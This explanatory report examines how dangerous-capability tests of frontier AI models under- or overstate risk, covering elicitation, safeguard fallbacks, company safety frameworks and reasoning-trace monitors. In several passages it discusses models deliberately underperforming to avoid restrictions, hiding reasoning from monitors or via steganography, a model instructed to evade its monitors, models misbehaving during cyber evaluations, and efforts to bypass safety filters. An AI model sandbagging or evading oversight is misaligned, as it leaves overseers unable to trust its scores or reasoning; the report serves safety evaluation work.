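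The error in the trend also affects plans that rely on advance warning. Barnett and Thiergart describe the "safety buffer" in the first versions of Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's safety frameworks. The idea is to set a warning level low enough that testers notice a milder form of a dangerous ability before the dangerous form arrives. In the example, a forecast based on the scores would predict a rise of 9 points before the next test, but capability would rise by 15. The milder and more dangerous forms might also arrive together, and then even a correct estimate of the trend would give no warning.

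### Weak elicitation and outdated models

Weak prompts and scaffolds are the most familiar source of the gap, as in GPT-4 Turbo's first results on buffer overflows. Smaller losses can also compound into a large one, as *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) illustrates. If a test has nine separate small flaws and each preserves 95% of the model's performance, the score is 63% of what it could have been. If each preserves 90%, that figure is 39%.

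This arithmetic is valid only if the losses are independent. Often they aren't, because a model that can reason at length may not need an elaborate scaffold. Gringras and Salahshoor tried to trace a real case on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of software problems, in which the score fell from 80.8% to 9.9% over nine steps. They had measurements for only three of the steps, and all three also involved a switch to an older model, so the result is an illustration rather than an estimate.

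Their main study is about a different source of error, the age of the models that researchers test. They used a language model to screen 112,303 papers and found 18,574 that evaluated a language model on practical tasks in fields such as medicine, law, education and coding. For 12,668 of these, they compared the best model in the paper with the best one available when the researchers ran their tests. They measured the difference on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale on which GPT-5 scores 150.

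The median paper was 10.45 points behind, which is more than the 7.9 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. Papers were also falling further behind, by about 4 points a year.

The size of the lag is less certain than its existence, because fewer than a fifth of the papers with readable full text gave the date of their tests. Gringras and Salahshoor therefore usually assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication. Assuming no delay raised the median to 14.84 points, and assuming a delay of a year lowered it to 3.83. For the 746 papers that gave a usable date, the median was only 3.52. That figure doesn't depend on assumed dates, but these papers may not be typical. Medical papers, for example, reported the date far more often than coding papers did.

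An old model may be well elicited, but its score is misleading when read as a measure of what AI in general can do. The papers encourage this reading. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of the abstracts drew conclusions about AI in general instead of the models tested. Readers often can't correct for the test condition either, because only 21% of papers on models with a reasoning mode stated anywhere in the full text whether it was on.

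The study doesn't show that newer models would have overturned the findings, because nobody repeated the tests on them. It also found no sign that papers with negative conclusions used models further behind than papers with positive ones, which would be surprising if outdated models were the main reason for the negative results. The papers are about ordinary applications, not dangerous capabilities. But a policymaker who relies on them to judge, say, how well AI can do laboratory work could still be a model generation or more out of date.

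### Testing a model through its safeguards

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, outside testers could use the latest model, but a weaker one answered some of their requests. Fable 5 is the same model as Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards and is available only to selected organisations. Fable 5's filters screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities into a rival. Claude Opus 4.8, the weaker model, answers the requests they flag.

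Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. But dangerous capability tests consist largely of the requests that the filters are meant to catch. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that the testing company Vals AI got refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions.

Testers saw different results depending on how they accessed Fable 5. Anthropic's own apps switched to Opus 4.8. Its programming tool, Claude Code, recorded the switch only in a separate log, so a tester who read only the answers could attribute Opus 4.8's work to Fable 5. Developers who connected to Fable 5 directly got a refusal unless they had chosen to allow the switch to Opus 4.8.

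Vals AI scored Fable 5 both with Opus 4.8 answering the refused questions and with every refusal counted as wrong. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 got 93.18% and ranked second by the first method, but got 55.56% and ranked 94th by the second. Neither score measures how well Fable 5 does science, because the first mixes two models and the second treats questions Fable 5 never saw as ones it couldn't answer. The overall Vals index differed only slightly, at 75.14% and 74.92%, so a reader who looked only at the average would have missed the problem.

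Evaluators can also leave out the affected tasks. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it did alone, while the pass rate was 17.6% on those where Opus 4.8 had taken over. But the filters didn't trigger at random, so one group of tasks may have been harder than the other. ARC Prize didn't run its verified tests because Anthropic required customers to let it keep their prompts for 30 days, and ARC Prize wanted to keep its questions private.

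A refusal is easier to notice than a safeguard that makes a model's answers worse. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Ready, 2026) quotes launch documents saying that Anthropic made Fable 5 less effective on requests to help build advanced AI models, without switching models or telling the user. Anyone who tested at launch whether the public version could speed up AI research might have got a low score with no indication that a safeguard had caused it.

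The size of this gap depends on the actor. An ordinary user gets Fable 5 with its filters, and in Anthropic's cybersecurity tests the filters stopped it from making any progress. A thief with a copy of the model would get something like Mythos 5, which scored far ahead of Opus 4.8 at writing exploits. Someone who found a reliable way past the filters would be in a similar position. Anthropic offered rewards for a general bypass method and received no such method in over 1,000 hours of testing, but the AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short trial.

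Testing the model without its filters can also understate risk. The blogger paddo quotes Anthropic's finding that Fable 5.1 with its fallbacks measured slightly less aligned than Mythos 5.1 alone, because the older models it fell back to answered some requests that Mythos 5.1 would have refused. Testers therefore have to examine the complete product as well as the model inside it. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same split between a public and a restricted version, so the problem is likely to recur.

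### Abilities that prompting misses

Sometimes a model has an ability that no reasonable prompt brings out. Testers usually can't tell this apart from a real lack of ability, since they see the same failure in both cases. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) gets around this by training models to show certain skills only when the prompt contains a password. The researchers knew what each model could do with the password, so they could check how much of that ability a tester could recover without it.

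Fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrow set of examples, often recovered the hidden skill with a few good demonstrations. This could work even when the demonstrations covered only part of the subject, which suggests that the model already had the skill and didn't learn it from the training. Reinforcement learning often worked without demonstrations, though somewhat less reliably, when the researchers could judge the model's answers.

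These results are encouraging for testers who can fine-tune, but worrying for anyone who relies on prompting alone. However, the researchers hid the skills by only one method, and they acknowledge that natural failures of elicitation may be different. Abilities hidden in other ways could be easier or harder to recover. A model might also deliberately underperform if it inferred that a high score would lead to restrictions.

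### When a test overstates the risk

A tester can make a model look more dangerous than it is by giving it help that a real user wouldn't have. Feedback on wrong answers had this effect on Humanity's Last Exam, where a real user often couldn't check the answers.

Repeated attempts have a similar effect. A model that succeeds in 10% of independent attempts has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten, so whether it passes a 50% threshold depends on how many attempts it is allowed. The higher figure is realistic for someone searching for flaws in software they have downloaded, since they can try again as often as they like. It is too high for someone breaking into a bank whose alarm goes off after the first failure.

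The best score from many prompts is also partly luck. Suppose a tester tries ten prompts on the same 100 tasks, and each prompt has a true success rate of 42%. If the chance errors are independent, the best of the ten scores will average almost 50%, and the model may seem to reach the threshold. The tester can avoid this by choosing a prompt on one set of tasks and measuring its score on another.

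Question format can also distort results. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, tested this on benchmarks of safe behaviour, such as tests for social bias and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Models gave safe answers more often in free replies than in multiple choice, by 4.8 points on the bias questions and 19.6 on the sycophancy questions. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, multiple choice gave the higher score, by 9.2 points. A program extracted the multiple-choice answers while a language model judged the free replies, so the differences come from the whole procedure and not just the wording.

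In the main experiment, six models answered the questions directly and through three scaffolds, which gave 60,112 scored answers. Two of the scaffolds changed the average safety score by less than a point. The third, map-reduce, lowered it by 7.3 points. Map-reduce splits each question into parts, gives them to separate copies of the model and combines their answers. This usually dropped the list of options, so the copies answered a different kind of question from the benchmark's.

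Models differed widely from the average. With map-reduce, Claude Opus 4.6's rate of safe answers on the sycophancy questions fell by 16.8 points, while Llama 4's rose by 18.8 points. No single margin could correct both scores. Gringras measured how models behave, not what they can do, so the numbers don't apply to dangerous capability tests. But they are a reason to check whether a score changes with the format before adding a margin to it.

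### What people could draw out, and what new inputs could trigger

When a model fails a dangerous capability test, developers want to conclude that it is safe enough, which requires an upper limit on what it could do. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* distinguishes two limits that people often confuse. The first is on what a human attacker could get out of the model by prompting, scaffolding or training it. The second is on what the model might do by itself if an input in real use triggered behaviour that the tests hadn't.

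For human attackers, the argument rests on comparing their skill and effort with those of a red team, a group the developer hires to play the attacker. A red team with 100 full-time members probably has more people and more expertise than all the lone terrorists who might try the same thing. It doesn't have to outdo everyone who works on open-source scaffolds, because lone attackers can use only what those people publish, and the red team can use it too. If such a team fails, the criminal group in the earlier example would very likely fail as well. The team's failure can't give the same assurance about an intelligence agency, whose skills and budget are mostly secret.

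Barnett and Thiergart accept this argument in principle but doubt that current evaluations are thorough enough to support it. They would give testers advantages that attackers don't have, such as a version of the model without safety training and permission to fine-tune it. The argument then depends on the developer's security, because an attacker who steals the model gets the same advantages. The argument also goes out of date as scaffolds improve. Redwood Research suggests repeating the tests regularly, but this works only while the developer can still restrict the model, which it can't do once the public has downloaded it.

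Comparing people doesn't help with the second limit, since no attacker is involved. Instead, the developer has to argue that whatever held the model back in the test is gone. One way to support this is to test a version trained to follow all instructions, including harmful ones. If a model avoids dangerous tasks in general, it will probably avoid them during that training too, and the training will correct this behavior. But the training wouldn't correct a weakness that appears only on the tasks in the final test.

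The developer can also train the model on the dangerous task itself. According to Redwood Research, this works only if any underperformance in the test also shows up on the training tasks and the training removes it. Suppose a developer trains the model on five of ten dangerous tasks and tests it on the other five, one of which is secretly cooperating with another model. If the model does badly at that task, it may be underperforming on that task alone, and training on the first five wouldn't necessarily change this.

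The second condition requires people who can demonstrate a good performance or at least recognise one. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, models check their score about eight times as often as human experts. A model trained to imitate the experts might therefore learn a method that suits it less well than its own, and the test would understate what it can do. Reinforcement learning lets a model look for its own methods, but only if the graders can tell the results are good.

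Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations can't reliably establish an upper limit on what an autonomous AI system might do, because nobody can train a model on kinds of attack that nobody has discovered. Redwood Research treats this as an empirical question whose answer varies from case to case. The password experiments support Redwood Research's view for skills that people can demonstrate, since fine-tuning often brought out abilities that the model otherwise showed only when given a password. They are much less reassuring about abilities beyond those of the people running the test, where Barnett and Thiergart's argument is strongest.

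## Which test conditions do developers and governments specify?

Most rules on dangerous capabilities describe what a model might be able to do and let the developer decide how to test for it. Several would allow a developer to test with a poor scaffold and a small token budget.

Three of the main texts are company policies. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July. OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, and Google DeepMind published version 3 of its Frontier Safety Framework that September. In July 2025, the European Union published a code of practice for general-purpose AI, with a chapter on safety and security. Signing the code is voluntary, and following it is a recognised way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. SB 53, a California law, took effect in January 2026.

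| Text | Test conditions named | Must tests match an attacker's resources? | Safety margin | What the developer must publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | None | No | None stated | Evaluations and results, with redactions |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Highest settings, best available scaffolds, few refusals, sometimes fine-tuning | Yes | None stated, but results count as a lower bound | Scope of testing and results, sometimes summarised |
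| Google DeepMind, version 3 | Scaffolds and other additions | No | Yes, size not stated | No list of conditions |
| EU code | Computing power, scaffolds, tools, fine-tuning, prompts | Yes | Yes, size not stated | A summary where necessary (the EU gets the full report) |
| SB 53 | None | No | None | A summary of assessments and results |

None of the five sets a minimum number of tokens or attempts, and none requires a no-CoT test.

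### What the rules require

The EU code is the most specific. Signatories must use state-of-the-art elicitation, such as by changing how much computing power a model can use while it answers, including how long it reasons. Testing must elicit at least as much from the model as the relevant attackers realistically could, and must match the scaffolds and tools that people are likely to use with the model.

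In the earlier example of the criminal group, the EU code would require the developer to test with something like the group's setup instead of a simple scaffold. The code also requires a safety margin that allows for under-elicitation and for later improvements to the model. But it doesn't set the margin's size, so a developer could defend either 10 points or 20.

Under OpenAI's framework, tests should similarly approximate everything that the adversary in the threat model could extract, using a version of the model that rarely refuses. OpenAI adds fine-tuning if it plans to release the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), because anyone could then fine-tune the model. A test with the best available scaffold may overstate what a novice could do, but OpenAI treats any one round of elicitation as a lower bound on capability, since better scaffolds may appear later.

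Some of OpenAI's threshold definitions include a test condition. The Critical level in cybersecurity refers to a model with tools. One way to reach Critical in biology is for a model connected to laboratory equipment to make a biological threat without human help. A test without tools couldn't rule out either of these, with or without written chain-of-thought reasoning.

Google DeepMind times its tests to leave a margin, using an "alert threshold" that a model should reach before its capabilities become dangerous. The company also aims to give the model suitable scaffolds, so that the tests cover the systems people will probably build with it. Its framework doesn't state how far below the dangerous level the threshold should be.

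SB 53 regulates disclosure more than testing. Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they define and assess their thresholds, and must summarise their risk assessments when they release a new model. A developer that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation. The threat of a fine makes published commitments more credible, but it also gives developers a reason to commit to less, because a vague commitment to "appropriate" elicitation is harder to break than a stated token budget. Anthropic keeps a separate compliance document for such laws, so its Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary.

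### How Anthropic stopped fixing its test methods in advance

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, this version matched capability levels with required safeguards. Anthropic committed to pause if a model was about to reach a level before the safeguards were ready.

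The first version also committed Anthropic to using 1% of compute for elicitation and keeping a sixfold buffer in "effective compute", a measure of training that counts better algorithms as well as more computing power. Anthropic was to repeat its tests whenever effective compute had grown fourfold, or sooner if enough time had passed.

Suppose a model trained with 100 units of effective compute passes with a sixfold buffer. Models should then stay below the dangerous level until about 600 units. Anthropic would test again by 400 units at the latest, so it should notice the danger before a model reaches it. This works only if the first test can predict what a model with six times the effective compute could do, which is much harder than measuring what the current model can do.

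In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy. The review, still on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026), lists several failures. Some evaluations lacked chain-of-thought prompting or best-of-N (generating several answers and keeping the best), two of the simplest ways to raise a score. The models may still have written out some reasoning unprompted, so these weren't necessarily no-CoT tests. Anthropic thought the risk of substantial under-elicitation was low and began to track such gaps systematically.

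In one domain, Anthropic hadn't designed its evaluations to establish the sixfold buffer. It said its methods couldn't predict a buffer with confidence, so it had relied on observation and rough forecasts. It considered the risk minimal while capabilities were improving fairly smoothly, but said numerical predictions might become necessary later.

The review also found that one round of testing finished three days late because staff were improving their elicitation. Anthropic responded by lengthening the interval between tests from three months to six, to avoid rushing them. Testing less often can make each score more accurate, but it also gives a model more time to improve between tests.

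Version 2.0, which Anthropic released with the review, dropped the 1% rule and the sixfold buffer. Evaluators now had to match the effort they expected from potential adversaries and estimate informally how further progress would change the results. Anthropic also stopped specifying its evaluations in advance. It argued that fixed tests could miss new risks or trigger safeguards too early, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one.

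The trade was reasonable in some respects. A developer could spend 1% of its compute on a scaffold that doesn't suit the model, while a rule about adversaries at least addresses the right comparison. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) kept that rule and added detail. It called for testers to use models without the safety training that might hide an ability, and to consider what a realistic attacker could gain from scaffolding, fine-tuning and expert prompting.

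Version 3.0, a complete rewrite in February 2026, went further. Anthropic cites competition, not testing, as the main reason for the rewrite. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace, so it no longer promises to meet its strictest recommendations alone. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post, Anthropic's Holden Karnofsky wrote that he expected the move away from binding commitments to upset some people, but pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise them.

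Version 3.4 no longer contains the instruction to match an adversary's elicitation. Anthropic now promises to put "significant effort" into investigating the case for risk, and to publish the evaluations and results in a Risk Report every three to six months. It says it can't yet specify in much detail beforehand which evaluations will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. Instead, it says a developer should make a strong argument that its models are safe. It acknowledges that developers may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment.

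An outsider could check whether a company had spent 1% of its compute on elicitation, but would have to judge whether an argument is strong. Anthropic's policy requires outside review of a Risk Report only if the models it covers have crossed the AI research threshold and the company has heavily redacted the public version. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee Anthropic, can request a review at other times.

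### Thresholds based on real-world effects

The thresholds in version 3.4 describe what people could do with a model in the real world. The threshold for novel biological or chemical weapons is whether a well-resourced team could use the model in place of one of the few hundred world-leading specialists it would otherwise need. Anthropic gives the example of a programme with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top universities, and its baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. This description of the attacker is fairly precise, but it doesn't specify how long testers should let such a team work or what tools they should provide.

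The policy has no separate threshold for cybersecurity, although Anthropic tests for it.

A model crosses Anthropic's threshold for AI research if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It also crosses the threshold if AI progress doubles in speed, probably because of automated research, and seems likely to accelerate further. Anthropic defines doubling as two years of ordinary progress in one year, so if effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, it would have to grow about 81-fold.

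In July 2026, Anthropic clarified that a large contribution from AI isn't enough to cross the threshold if overall progress stays level. Suppose progress was ninefold a year at its fastest without much help from AI, but has become harder, so that people alone would now manage only fourfold. If AI doubles that slower pace, fitting two years of progress into one, progress becomes sixteenfold a year. Anthropic wouldn't consider the threshold crossed, because doubling the earlier ninefold pace would mean 81-fold progress a year.

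No benchmark measures this directly. When Anthropic ruled out an earlier AI research threshold for Claude Opus 4.6, it said that doing so was already becoming harder and relied on more subjective judgments than it would like.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, disputes a more recent decision of this kind. METR had estimated that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3, but Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5.2 didn't cross the threshold. If METR's figure compares research with and without AI, even a factor of 3 wouldn't establish whether the model met Anthropic's definition, though it would still be a very large effect for a policy to treat as below the threshold.

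### Biology tests in recent system cards

The biology tests in the Mythos 5.2 card, published in November 2026, resemble what the threshold describes more closely than exam questions would. Teams of experts had 16 hours to work with the model on two scenarios, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one about rare earths. In the first scenario, 13 of 16 participants said they couldn't have finished in that time without the model, as did 14 of 16 in the second.

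Graders estimated that people without the model would need 15 working days to reproduce its work, up from 8.4 days for Claude Opus 5.5's work. But no report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic found the model very good at reviewing literature and analysing data, but poor at judging which ideas were new or which technical details mattered.

The conditions could bias this result in either direction. Participants may have been wrong about what they could have done alone, and an estimate from graders is weaker evidence than a comparison group that worked without the model. But a weapons programme would have far more than 16 hours. The teams also reported serious problems with the software and tools around the model, so a better scaffold might have helped them do more.

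Mowshowitz agrees that the model falls short of CB-2, Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons, but asks what score would have reached it, which the policy does not specify.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 tests rely more on the model working alone. In Bio-Probe, whose description Turner quotes, the model estimates the probability that an experiment will support a hypothesis. The test uses 21 experimental results that seven academics hadn't made public, so the model couldn't have memorised them. In another test, EUREKA-Bench, the model has to invent and build a method for a prediction task in computational biology. OpenAI scores the method's accuracy and novelty separately. It calls both Bio-Probe and EUREKA-Bench exploratory.

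The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates the evaluations OpenAI used to assess each biology threshold from "additional informational assessments". This helps readers see which tests counted towards a rating, but they also need to know each test's conditions to interpret a low score.

OpenAI also adjusts for refusals by counting them as successes, according to a passage from the September system card quoted in the commentary *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next*. Suppose a model refuses 20 of 100 questions and answers 48 of the other 80 correctly. Its raw score is 48% and its adjusted score is 68%. If it had answered all 100 questions with the same accuracy, it would have scored 60%.

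OpenAI calls the adjusted score a conservative upper bound, but it is conservative only about refusals. A better scaffold or more attempts could still raise the model's score above 68%. The adjustment can also make a model that refuses more often look more capable. According to the commentary, this probably explains the few large increases in Astra's biology scores.

A more direct solution is to test a version that doesn't refuse. SecureBio tested multiple variants of GPT-6.2 Astra, including one such version. It got access on 26 October, sent preliminary findings four days later and delivered its final report on 13 November. It found mixed changes in biology scores compared with earlier models, with no clear jump. It also found that an early version without the external filters rarely refused requests about evading screening, and OpenAI then supplied a version that refused them all. Less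 than three weeks is enough to find a problem like this, but it leaves little time to develop new scaffolds or fine-tune the model.

### Cybersecurity and AI research

OpenAI gave its first Critical rating under conditions that included tools. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, the model can attack many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. In the expert-led tests described earlier, the model had real software to attack, so the conditions were close to those in the threshold.

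Two months earlier, OpenAI had placed GPT-5.6 one level lower. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* reports that the Sol and Terra models could find flaws and pieces of exploits but couldn't carry out complete attacks on hardened targets by themselves. That rating depended much more on the test conditions than Astra's did, because a failed attack might have succeeded with more tokens or a scaffold that preserved more of the model's reasoning.

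Anthropic ran its cyber tests on Mythos 5.1, the version with fewer safeguards. It reports that Mythos 5.1 did much better than Claude Opus 5 on almost all of them, including tests on the Firefox browser and open-source software. Testing this version avoids the problem that outside testers had with Fable 5, when a weaker model answered many of their cybersecurity questions.

For AI research, OpenAI's tests include MLE-Bench Revised, with its three scored submissions. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra reached OpenAI's High level while the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol did not. This level also concerns real-world effect, since it compares the model's effect with that of giving every OpenAI researcher a capable research engineer as an assistant. Anthropic compared Mythos 5.1 with its own researchers and with the current pace of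 progress. After outside testing, METR agreed with Anthropic's assessment that the risk was low.

Evidence from outside the tests can also change a rating. Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low" after companies disclosed that models had misbehaved during cybersecurity evaluations.

### Where a no-CoT result would matter

Neither OpenAI's overview of GPT-6 Astra nor Anthropic's summary for Mythos 5.1 cites a no-CoT score as a reason for a rating in biology, cybersecurity or AI research. This is mostly sensible for misuse. An attacker can let the model reason and use tools, so a score measured without them would usually understate what the model could help the attacker do.

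This omission matters more when safety depends on reading the model's reasoning. OpenAI found that Astra controls what it writes in its reasoning traces better than GPT-5.6 Sol does, and is less likely to write anything incriminating there. OpenAI hasn't seen evidence that Astra hides complex reasoning inside ordinary text, so it infers that the risk of evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

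A no-CoT test could help establish how difficult a task Astra can complete without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI instead instructed Astra to evade its monitors while it could still write out its reasoning. Someone who relies on the monitors needs to know both how well Astra can control its written reasoning, which OpenAI's tests measured, and how much it can do without any.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) bases part of its safety argument on the claim that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. It also lists as a limitation that these capabilities may be stronger than Anthropic believes. Measurements like Ward and colleagues' estimate of about three minutes for GPT-5.5 could support or weaken such a claim, but they would have to cover the particular steps involved in sabotage.

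Google DeepMind has come closest to making tests without chain of thought (CoT) part of a safety framework. The February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework proposed automated monitoring of written reasoning for models that might start to undermine human control. It added that developers might need other safeguards once a model could reason effectively in ways people can't monitor, but it didn't specify a no-CoT score at which that would happen.

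### Guidance and an outside grade

The AI Security Institute's elicitation protocol is more practical for testers than most of the rules because it names specific prompting and scaffolding methods. A company could use these to decide what "state-of-the-art" elicitation means under the EU code. But the protocol is guidance that the Institute can't force developers to follow.

The Institute's own experiments also show why a fixed list would go out of date. In one set of cybersecurity tests, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens. A rule setting a minimum of 10 million, which might have seemed generous, would have let those runs end too early.

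*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* graded twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best practices found across the twelve would have scored 52%, so much of the possible improvement wouldn't require new methods. Common weaknesses included having no numerical limit on acceptable risk and no clear capability level at which development would pause.

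These grades cover what companies had written down by 2025, before Anthropic's rewrite. They don't measure how well companies test, so a company that elicits its models' capabilities thoroughly but publishes little about it would get a low grade.

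## Which condition should set a safety threshold?

Before choosing a condition, a developer has to decide what the score will be used for. The 2014 *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, published jointly by three American professional bodies, defines validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support an interpretation of test scores for a proposed use. A test therefore has to be validated for each use. A mathematics test might be good evidence about which course a student should take next but poor evidence about how well the student's teacher teaches.

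Under the Standards, a score can be misleading because the test leaves out part of the ability, as when a model has to attack a network without tools, or because something irrelevant affects the score, such as a tester who reveals which answers are wrong. That help is irrelevant if the attacker in the threat model couldn't also check the answers.

*Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (Kane, 2013) treats validation as checking an argument. The tester spells out the steps from the score to the decision and looks for weak ones. In the earlier example, a model completed 42% of a set of intrusion tasks with a simple scaffold. To conclude that the model needs no extra safeguards, the developer has to assume that it would do about as well on similar tasks, that any score under 50% is tolerable, and that the criminal group would get about the same performance from the model, which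 was false.

Some theorists object that the Standards' definition treats what a score means and whether people should use it as one question. Separating them helps here, because a score of 42% can accurately measure what the model does with a simple scaffold and still be a bad basis for the decision.

Lee Cronbach's textbook *Essentials of Psychological Testing* separates maximum performance, the best people can do when they try, from typical performance, what they usually do. A driving examiner sees something close to a learner's best driving, while an insurer would rather know how they usually drive. A misuse threshold concerns maximum performance, because attackers can pick the conditions that suit them. The threshold still needs to state a budget, much as a definition of the ability measured by a timed test needs to state a speed. For a monitored agent, a year of honest-looking traces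 would support the claim that it *doesn't* hide its reasoning, which is about typical performance, but not the claim that it *can't*, which is about maximum performance.

### Testing with the strongest elicitation available

One option is to test every model with the best prompts, scaffold and budget that anyone can put together. The main argument for this is that many people will keep looking for something better. If 500 people each have an independent 1% chance of finding a much stronger scaffold, there is about a 99% chance that at least one of them will. If that person publishes it, someone with no skill can download it. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can respond by restricting access, but one that has released the weights can't, because the copies are on other people's computers.

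There is no natural limit to how strong a test condition can be. A test with unlimited money, expert prompting and perfect feedback will put many models over the threshold, including some that no likely attacker could use so well. Those false alarms do harm, because defenders need capable models too. CSIS notes that after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, the company used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 logged events in hours instead of days.

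Supporters can reply that the strongest test is most useful when a model fails it. As with the red team discussed earlier, weaker human attackers would then very likely fail as well, so one result covers many threat models. If the model passes, the developer can run narrower tests to find out who could really use it. This reply works for a hosted model, but narrower tests are much less useful with open weights, since nobody knows who will have the model in two years or what they will run it with.

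### Matching a realistic attacker

CSIS describes risk differently, using ladders and gates. A gate is the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible for a particular actor. The ladder is what the actor can use to reach it, such as money, expertise, equipment and staff. AI adds to these resources, but actors differ in which ones they lack. In August 2026, for example, researchers used AI models to design thousands of candidate bacteriophage genomes, synthesised and tested nearly 300, and recovered 16 working viruses. They needed expert staff, specially tuned models, DNA synthesis and a lot of laboratory screening, so the same models would be nearly useless to a novice with only a laptop.

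CSIS therefore wants tests to measure what a model adds to the tools an actor already has. Suppose a state programme would succeed at some harmful project 70% of the time without a model and 75% with it, while a novice would go from 2% to 12%. The state is much more likely to succeed, but the model adds only 5 percentage points to its success rate, compared with 10 for the novice. A rule that flagged any model tested with a state's resources at a success rate above 50% would flag every model, including ones that contributed nothing.

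The weakness is that somebody has to choose which attacker to assume. A developer that wants to release a model has a reason to assume one with little money or skill, but real attackers can hire experts, pool their money or steal a better scaffold. CSIS would take part of this choice away from developers. It recommends that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation work with other agencies, national laboratories and independent experts on protocols for each kind of actor, comparing what novices, experts, organisations and states can do with and without a model.

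That would help, although officials would be guessing about attackers too. It takes little extra work to check how much the verdict depends on the guess. If doubling the attacker's assumed budget would move a model across the threshold, the developer shouldn't put much weight on a result below it.

### Using the no-CoT score when safety depends on reading the trace

Neither of these approaches helps much when the safeguard is a monitor that reads the model's reasoning trace. That safeguard depends on how much the model can work out without writing it down, so Ward and colleagues suggest that AI companies track no-CoT time horizons. They also worry that, in the longer term, a model that does much of its reasoning unwritten may drift away from human patterns of thought, because human text no longer constrains how it reasons. Such a model would be harder to understand and might be more likely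 to scheme.

One objection is that anyone relying on a monitor needs an upper bound on hidden reasoning, and the horizon is only a lower bound. A model could learn steganography (encoding its reasoning in innocent-looking text) and so hide more reasoning than it can do in the no-CoT condition.

But a lower bound is enough to refute a safety argument. If a developer claims that its model would have to write out a certain step of a sabotage plan, and the model reliably does that step with no written reasoning, the claim is false and the developer should stop trusting a monitor that depends on it. A low no-CoT score isn't sufficient reason to trust the monitor, because the score is only a lower bound on what the model can do without written reasoning.

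The score would have to come from tasks like the ones the agent does. Ward and colleagues found doubling times from 246 to 387 days in different subject areas, so an overall average could be out of date for a particular agent's work. They also calculate that models would manage almost 10 minutes of unwritten reasoning by 2030, even at the slow end of their uncertainty range. They think monitoring could become substantially less effective within a few years, even if models keep writing in ordinary language.

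### Reporting a curve instead of a score

McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting performance across a wide range of computing budgets instead of as a single number, and treating the rules on feedback, resubmission and parallel runs as part of the test's definition. Results at large budgets are evidence about well-resourced attackers, and results at small budgets are evidence about what people with little money could do, so one set of runs can inform several threat models. For safety thresholds, they would compare models under the same protocol and over the same range of budgets, or explicitly account for any differences.

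A regulator might complain that a curve doesn't provide a yes-or-no answer. Worse, a developer could cite whichever part looks most reassuring.

A regulator could instead base the threshold on how much someone would have to spend per task for a model to succeed half the time. If that amount is $200 for one model and $20,000 for another, a rule could require safeguards once it falls within the attacker's means. Somebody still has to decide what those means are, but a curve of success rate against spending lets readers who disagree look up the result for a different budget.

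A more serious limitation is that computing power is only one of the conditions that vary. McFadyen and colleagues call their own results a conservative lower bound and point out that comparable tests don't guarantee full elicitation. A curve drawn with a scaffold that discards a model's reasoning could be flat at every budget and still fall far below what the model can do. A developer relying on curves would need several, each drawn with a different scaffold.

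### Could a no-CoT score give early warning of misuse?

A no-CoT test could serve as a general early warning if its score rose before dangerous scaffolded capability did. A developer could then run it on every new model and run the expensive tests only when the score passed a set level. The test needs no elaborate scaffold and few tokens, and Ward and colleagues describe their own tests as cheap to run.

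Using the no-CoT horizon to predict the scaffolded one is unreliable because the two grow at different rates. Suppose a model has a no-CoT horizon of 3 minutes and a scaffolded horizon of 2 hours, which is 40 times longer. A developer concerned about 4-hour tasks assumes that this ratio will hold and sets an alarm for when the no-CoT horizon reaches 6 minutes. If the no-CoT horizon doubles every 373 days, the alarm goes off after 373 days. That is six to eight months after the scaffolded horizon reached 4 hours, because by then it has passed 8 hours if it doubles every 182 days, or 14 hours if it doubles every 131 days.

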